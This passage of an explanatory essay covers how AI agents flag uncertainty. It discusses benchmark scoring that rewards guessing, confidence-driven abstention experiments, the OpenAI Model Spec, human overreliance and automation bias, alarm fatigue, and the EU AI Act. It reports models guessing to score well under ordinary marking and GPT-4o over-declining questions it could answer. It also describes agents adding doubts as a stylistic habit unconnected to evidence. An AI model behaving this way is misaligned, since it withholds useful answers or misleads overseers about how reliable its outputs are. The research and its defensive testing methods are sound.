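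The guessing argument explains why an agent might answer when it should decline, but it applies differently to flags. If the grader ignores flags, an agent that gives its best answer and adds "only two similar cases" scores the same as one that gives the answer alone. Ordinary marking therefore doesn't penalise the flag, but it also gives the agent no reason to make it accurate, and a test of whether a code repair works has nowhere to record one. The Princeton team's 2026 reliability scores partly fill this gap because they give credit for calibrated confidence.

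It is less certain how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which decides how to train its own models regardless of what public rankings reward. The table shows that a developer can cut a model's errors by about two-thirds while most benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. The mathematical argument shows that the incentive exists, but it can't show how much the incentive affects training.

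### Marking against a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose to put the rule into the instructions for each question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

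which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. The threshold has the same form as the cost rule for handing over a decision. An operator who gains $1,000 from a right answer and loses $19,000 from a wrong one should set $t$ at 95%.

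The two OpenAI models would have had these scores per 100 questions, if their answers had stayed the same:

| Threshold | Loss per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order of the two models. But at a threshold of 50% or more, a model that never answers outscores both. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so it too guessed more than these rules would reward. Neither model was told about a penalty, and they might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

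Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, because a hidden penalty leaves developers to guess how cautious a model should be. When the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every setting. A tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model answers fewer as the threshold rises, and that at a threshold of 75%, more than 75% of its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while well-known rankings still reward guessing.

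The method has limits, some of which its developers acknowledge. It counts every wrong answer as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong birthday. It leaves out questions whose answer depends on something the user did not mention. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because an agent that finds nothing still gains by it under ordinary marking.

### What governs whether a model declines

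A threshold works only if the model can compare it with some internal signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton tested whether models do this. They gave 1,000 four-option questions made from SimpleQA to GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its choice, after correcting the scale on separate questions.

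They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though in fact all of them had one. GPT-4o behaved as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Could decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

Low confidence was the best predictor of declining to answer. An increase of ten percentage points in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to decline, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia.

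GPT-4o would have correctly answered most of the questions it declined. Per 100 questions, declining avoided 22.9 wrong answers but lost 33.7 right ones, so it was worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer was at least 1.5 times the reward for a right one. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, the team changed the confidence directly. They measured how Gemma 3's internal activations differed when it was confident and when it was not, then added that difference to its activations as it worked on 500 questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Between these two settings, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but its wrong answers rose from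 about 14 to 43 per 100 questions because it answered so many more.

This is good evidence that the models had an internal signal and acted on it, but much weaker evidence that the signal tracked what they knew. Gemma's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, and the push changed how often it answered without giving it any new information about the questions. The models' stated confidence, which the team asked for separately, also helped predict when they would decline, though it was worse than the internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong.

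The last experiment came close to the instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose. The team told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, varied from 0 to 100%. All the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. At 80% confidence in an answer, GPT-4o was already as likely to decline as to answer when the stated threshold was about 46%. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, and the team had to choose from 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

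A model's willingness to guess depends heavily on its instructions. When GPT-4o was given the option to decline and warned to be careful, it was too cautious, while o4-mini almost never declined on SimpleQA. The four models in the experiment, all older ones, declined to answer between 27% and 82% of the same questions. Changing the model in an agent will therefore probably change the number of flags, even if the evidence stays the same.

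### What OpenAI asks for in writing

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, the spec treats indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification as better than giving confident information that may be wrong. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to limit the harm when a model understands a task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users what they need to decide for themselves.

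OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. A "guideline" is the easiest to override, because context alone is enough. In OpenAI's example, a user's request for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors as user-level in the early 2025 version, and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline.

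That difference matters to anyone who builds an agent on such a model. Suppose a company instructs its maintenance agent to write short, confident recommendations. The instruction does not mention uncertainty, but the model could reasonably take it as a reason to leave out the line about two precedents. The recommendation would contain no lie, but the supervisor would miss the most useful fact. A company that wants flags should ask for them explicitly, and preferably have its own software reject any recommendation that does not include the number of precedents.

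OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A false premise can be about past cases. For example, a supervisor might write, "These bearings always last a month after the first vibration, so plan the repair for the 30th." If 10 of 12 similar bearings failed within five days, a useful agent has to dispute the claim that they always last a month before it plans the repair.

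A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already contained the guideline on uncertainty when OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, but o4-mini declined 1% of the SimpleQA questions and got 75% wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models in use did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The newer model declined 52% of the questions, which suggests that training can bring behaviour closer to the rule, though SimpleQA tests short facts and not decisions based on a record.

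### Too much hedging

However, a model trained to admit doubt may admit it everywhere. If an agent attaches "evidence may be limited" to every recommendation, the supervisor learns nothing from the phrase. GPT-4o's results show that this worry is realistic. The model declined more than half of the questions and would have got most of those right.

Threshold marking partly discourages excessive hedging, because declining to answer earns nothing while a right answer earns a point. A model that hedges on everything scores zero, which is better than reckless guessing but worse than answering only when it is likely enough to be right. However, the penalty for mistakes has to suit the work. At a threshold of 90%, one mistake cancels nine right answers, so a model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones does best by declining every question.

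A model can also give a less specific answer instead of none. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn" as answers to a date question, and define behavioural calibration as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least $t$ confident. In the pump example, 83% of the similar bearings failed within five days and about 58% within 48 hours. At a threshold of 75%, the agent should predict a failure within five days, which the supervisor can plan around, and make no claim about 48 hours.

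### Doubt as a style

The harder objection is that a model may learn to sound doubtful where people usually do. Kirchhof and colleagues made this point about lists of doubts copied from similar texts. A model could learn that advice about rare machines often includes a caution, and add one whenever a machine has an unfamiliar name. These cautions would look like evidence-based flags for a long time, because rare machines usually have few precedents.

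| Pump model | Similar precedents | Agent that counts precedents | Agent that goes by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60 | No flag | No flag |
| Rare | 2 | Flag | Flag |
| Common | 2 | Flag | No flag |
| Rare | 60 | No flag | Flag |

A plant's ordinary records mostly contain the first two kinds of case, in which the two agents behave identically. The other two arise when a common pump develops a new fault, or when the plant has bought many of a once-rare model. Such cases may take years to occur, but a tester can create them in an afternoon by editing copies of the records.

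Kumaran and colleagues tested statistically whether the wording and topic of a question were as good as confidence at predicting when a model would decline to answer, and found that they were not. Their measure captured only 23% of the variation in their numerical summaries of wording, so a model could still have relied on some cue they missed. The models answered from memory, so there was also no record of cases for the researchers to change.

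### Changing the evidence and watching the flag

A direct test changes one part of the evidence at a time and holds everything else fixed. Suppose the starting record has 60 similar bearings, 57 of which failed within five days, and nothing has changed about the pump. The agent should attach no flag. The tester then gives it altered copies:

| Change to the copy | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
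| Remove 58 of the 60 cases | Flag thin evidence |
| Remove 58 cases and add 58 about conveyor motors | Still flag thin evidence |
| Change the outcomes so that 30 of the 60 failed | Flag varying outcomes |
| Add a log entry for a new lubricant | Flag changed conditions |
| Reword the request, or give the pump an unfamiliar name | Attach no flag |

The conveyor motors are there because an agent could learn to flag whenever it receives little text, and it would then pass the first test without counting anything relevant. The last row catches an agent that relies on the name.

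One altered copy of a case proves very little, since an agent's answers vary from run to run. Suppose two agents each flag thin evidence in half of their answers, and a tester gives both of them 100 cases, each in a thin version with few precedents and a version with many. The first agent flags at random, so it will flag only the thin version in about 25 cases and only the other version in another 25. The second agent flags 90% of the thin versions and 10% of the others, so it will flag only the thin version in about 81 cases and only the other version in about one. Both agents have the same overall rate of flags, so the tester has to compare how often each agent flags only the thin version with how often it flags only the other.

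The tester can also put the precedents back a few at a time and note when the flag disappears. If it disappears at about 15 cases with one wording and at 40 with another, the agent is responding partly to the wording. When a model's internals are accessible, the tester can use the steering method of Kumaran and colleagues to raise its confidence. If this removes the flag while the record still holds only two cases, the flag depends more on the model's confidence than on the record.

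A developer could also train the model on such pairs, rewarding it when its flag follows the evidence. The model might learn to recognise the kinds of editing in the training pairs, so the developer should keep some kinds of change for the final test. For thin evidence, it is simpler to have an ordinary program count the cases and print the number, as fixed programs do for MAKA's calculations, so that the model's habits of phrasing don't affect the count. The model still has to judge which cases are similar, so the test with the conveyor motors remains necessary.

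An agent could pass all of these tests and still set its threshold for flagging in the wrong place. If it stops flagging at five precedents, but its estimates stay unreliable until there are 20, its flags depend on the amount of evidence but appear too rarely. Only old cases with known outcomes can show where the threshold should be.

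## What people do with an AI's advice and its warnings

An accurate flag prevents a mistake only if the person reading it acts on it. Most experiments on this have used a chatbot or a simulated assistant instead of an agent, but the participants, like an agent's supervisor, must decide whether to accept a recommendation.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer. The team chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. They needed bad advice to test whether people defer to an AI when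 they shouldn't, because following good advice is sensible.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored answers. The next two experiments added payment for accuracy, and in the last one the advice appeared automatically beside every question.

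| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

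Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right on their own.

People in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 30 and people got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 76 and people got 10% right.

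Those who were paid gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore raised their expected earnings only when they were more than 50% sure, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose for language models with the threshold set at 50%. In experiment 3, where people were reminded of the payment at every question, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined and answered correctly a little more often. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but they still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people without AI.

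The experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. The advice was almost always wrong by design, and when the team put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these newer models were often right on all but the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether advice that is usually correct would reduce people's tendency to decline to answer by as much. If it did, that would often be an improvement. The stakes were also small, and the team did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, adds that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and did not test safeguards such as uncertainty labels or links to sources.

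### Warnings on right and wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested warnings of uncertainty. They gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half the answers began with a warning. One group saw first-person warnings such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

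The team attached the warnings at random, so a warning gave no information about whether the AI's answer was right. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never gave warnings | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a warning | 92.2% | 43.6% |
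| First-person group, answers with a warning | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a warning | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with a warning | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Warnings reduced reliance on wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, on right ones. Over all eight questions, people whose AI gave first-person warnings got 72.8% right, against 63.9% for people whose AI never gave warnings. People with no AI did about as well as the first-person group, at 74.2%. General warnings had a weaker effect overall, which was not statistically significant.

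A warning placed at random can still help if it prompts people to check the answer. People in the first-person group did their own internet search on 34% of the questions with a warning and 23% of those without. Checking may correct a wrong answer and usually leaves a right one unchanged.

The benefit of a warning depends on how many of the marked answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a warning lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore improved accuracy overall only if the AI was right on fewer than 8.4/(8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%, of the marked answers. For the general wording, the threshold is about 57%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they show why hedging every answer from a good AI would do harm. If 95% of the answers are right, the first-person warning lowers accuracy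 by about 2.4 points.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people can use an AI's uncertainty to separate good advice from bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence and having the AI ask the user questions each helped people follow right suggestions and resist wrong ones.

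### Doctors and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results don't apply directly to hospitals.

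Doctors can rely on an AI's advice too little or too much. To measure both problems, researchers separately count how often people whose own answer is wrong switch to right advice, and how often people whose own answer is right resist wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly ignored the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, but they also followed much of its wrong advice.

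| Who received the advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 10% | 86% |
| 46 physicians, all answers | 64% | 65% |
| 46 physicians, answers without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| 46 physicians, answers with a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

The dermatologists corrected 139 of their mistakes but changed 82 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI improved their accuracy only slightly. They would probably have improved more if they had trusted it more.

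The 46 physicians were more likely to follow the AI's advice when it came with a citation, and the increase was larger for wrong advice than for right advice. With citations, they corrected 43 more mistakes per 100 cases in which the AI could correct them, and abandoned 57 more right answers per 100 cases in which it could mislead them. If the citations caused the difference, they help overall only when there are at least four cases of the first kind for every three of the second. That would be true of an AI clearly better than the physician. But the researchers did not attach citations at random, and the answers that had them may have differed in other ways.

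In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned explanations at random. They asked 257 Chinese medical students to choose drugs for patients in 15 written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Some students saw one recommendation and others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". Half of each group also read an explanation. The students divided 100 points among five drugs before and after seeing the advice, so the team could measure how much the advice changed their choices.

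Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. On average, accuracy rose by about 3.3 points, but the losses came when a human check matters most. Khanna and colleagues attribute the losses to readers taking fluency as a sign that an answer is right, when a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the advice came as percentages and by 3.1 points if it came as a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues think that the percentages left students in doubt and that the explanation then settled the doubt in favor of the wrong answer. These figures compare advice with and without an explanation, so they don't show that percentages alone are harmful.

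Skill did not reliably protect people from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, its explanation lowered the scores of able students who were suitably unsure of themselves by 12.4 points. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, reports that experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow wrong advice. Both findings could be true if experts resist mainly because they are sure of their own answers, but a supervisor who faces thin evidence has good reason to be unsure.

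The best result for warnings shown to professionals comes from a randomized trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians', with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

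The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it didn't depend on ChatGPT's assessment of its own output. Weather models and machine tools get similar outside checks. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and the combined score doesn't show whether the physicians with the traffic light also rejected more of the sound recommendations.

### A number, a phrase or a named limit

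Small changes in a phrase can change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, yet their figures differ by 32 points. The figures come in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, an agent that picks its own wording could change a supervisor's decision without any change in the evidence. Developers can avoid this by choosing a set of phrases in advance.

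The same phrase also has different effects in different settings. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. Some of this agreement was accidental, because people who guess on a yes-or-no question will often match the AI. The answers also came with a paragraph of text and links to sources, which may have reassured people despite the hedge.

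A numeric confidence score is less vague than a phrase, but it can be wrong without looking wrong. An expert named Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a patient unlike any in its training the same score as a textbook case. The same problem arises when physical conditions change. A supervisor who reads "80%" can't tell that the figure comes from pumps that used a different lubricant.

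If the agent named a specific limit, such as "only three of the 12 similar cases involved this pump model", the supervisor would know what to check. None of these experiments compared such a flag with a number and a hedge, so the case for flags rests on reasoning. The findings on citations and explanations are a reason for caution, because a list of precedents looks like supporting evidence. In *Engaging with AI*, a display of the AI's past performance also seemed to make people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong. A supervisor who reads "12 similar cases, ten of which failed" may remember the ten and forget that the closest matches recovered.

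The agent could reduce this risk by stating the limit before the recommendation and listing the cases against the recommendation first. It should also leave out general arguments for the recommendation, since an explanation next to a percentage did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Microsoft's design guidance suggests openings such as "I am 60% confident that", but the company also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

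A plant could run such a test on old cases. Supervisors would see recommendations with no flag, a percentage, a hedge or a named limit, assigned at random, and some would be wrong. If supervisors resist 35% of the wrong ones without a flag, the plant would need about 170 wrong recommendations for each wording to detect a rise to 50%, or about 28 supervisors who see six each. In practice it would need more, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The test should include at least as many right recommendations, since a wording that makes supervisors reject everything would otherwise look like a success.

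### What a reviewer has to read

Even a well-worded flag is of little use if most flags are false. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and its flags catch 80% of the errors but also mark 10% of the sound decisions. It flags 40 errors and 95 sound decisions, 135 in all. A random sample of 135 decisions would contain about seven errors.

The share of flagged decisions that are wrong is

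$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all decisions that are wrong, $s$ is the share of errors that the flags catch and $f$ is the share of sound decisions that they mark by mistake. Here it is 30%.

Now suppose a better agent makes only ten errors, and its flags work exactly as well as before.

| | 50 errors in 1,000 | 10 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 135 | 107 |
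| Errors among the flags | 40 | 8 |
| Share of flags that mark an error | 30% | 7% |
| Errors in a random sample of the same size | 7 | 1 |
| Checking time per error found, at five minutes a flag | 17 minutes | 67 minutes |

Checking flagged items still finds errors far more often than checking a random sample, but 99 of the 107 flags are false, and the reviewer now does four times as much work for each error found. As agents improve, flags of the same quality will seem less useful to the people who read them.

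The data from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens if people react to a warning without checking properly. First-person warnings help only when fewer than 74% of the flagged decisions are sound. With 50 errors, 70% are sound, so the flags would help very slightly. With ten errors, 93% are sound, and the flags would cause about two more mistakes than they prevent. A supervisor with the skill and time to investigate each flag should do much better than laypeople answering quiz questions.

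If an agent has three kinds of flag, and each wrongly marks 10% of sound decisions independently of the others, 27% of sound decisions will have at least one flag. In the first example, that is about 257 of the 950 sound decisions, instead of 95 with one kind of flag.

One remedy is a stricter rule for flagging. Suppose the better agent's flags catch only 60% of errors but mark only 2% of sound decisions. Six of its 26 flags then mark errors. The reviewer has 81 fewer decisions to check and misses two more errors, which is worthwhile if a missed error costs less than about 40 checks. It would not be worthwhile for a $5 million compressor, so the rule should depend on the stakes. The agent can also combine flags that have the same cause. If a new lubricant affects 30 pumps, one message listing them is enough.

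### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, including real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A nurse who has silenced a heart monitor 20 times because a patient moved may be slow to come the next time it sounds. Ignoring alarms is partly sensible, since in the example with ten errors a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 93% of the time.

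Reviewer fatigue can remove most of the benefit of flags without showing in the records. If the reviewer opens only one flag in four and approves the rest, they correct only two of the eight flagged errors, but the log still shows that a person approved all 107 decisions.

The experiments above are too short to measure fatigue, which may take weeks to develop. The longest, with the radiologists, gave each person 50 cases. Anthropic's data on Claude Code cover months of use, but they can't distinguish fatigue from the shift to watching for trouble that Anthropic sees in experienced users.

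False alerts can also do harm when people believe them. The review *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors. A false warning that conditions have changed could similarly lead a supervisor to discard a good record and stop a pump that was running normally.

A plant can measure its reviewers' attention by inserting some decisions it knows are wrong among the flagged ones, with a safeguard that stops anyone from carrying them out. If reviewers catch nine of ten inserted errors in the first month and four of ten six months later, their attention has probably dropped. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The inserted errors also raise the share of flags that deserve attention, which may slow the decline.

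### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the information people receive about an AI system and their ability to oversee it. The strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity, so an agent that looks after a waterworks' pumps might qualify.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's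 output and stop it.

The Act describes limits mainly for the system as a whole. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with a manual that gives the agent's accuracy on bearing failures and warns against using it on submerged pumps. But the provider writes the manual before a given pump starts to vibrate, so it can't include the fact that this pump's lubricant was changed in May. A flag would give overseers that information when they decide. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 explicitly requires such a flag, although Article 14 lets overseers disregard the output "in any particular situation", and they need information about that situation to do this well.

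Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free.

Article 13 requires information that helps explain a system's output only where applicable, so Khanna and colleagues overstate it when they read it as a general requirement to provide explanations, which they argue would do harm. But their experiment does show that a provider could add explanations in good faith and make people follow more of the system's wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with appropriate use. They propose that regulators require randomized trials of a system's effect on decisions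 instead of prescribing a particular form of transparency. Kim and colleagues likewise advise against blanket rules on how AI systems should express uncertainty until there is more research.

There is some time for that research. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
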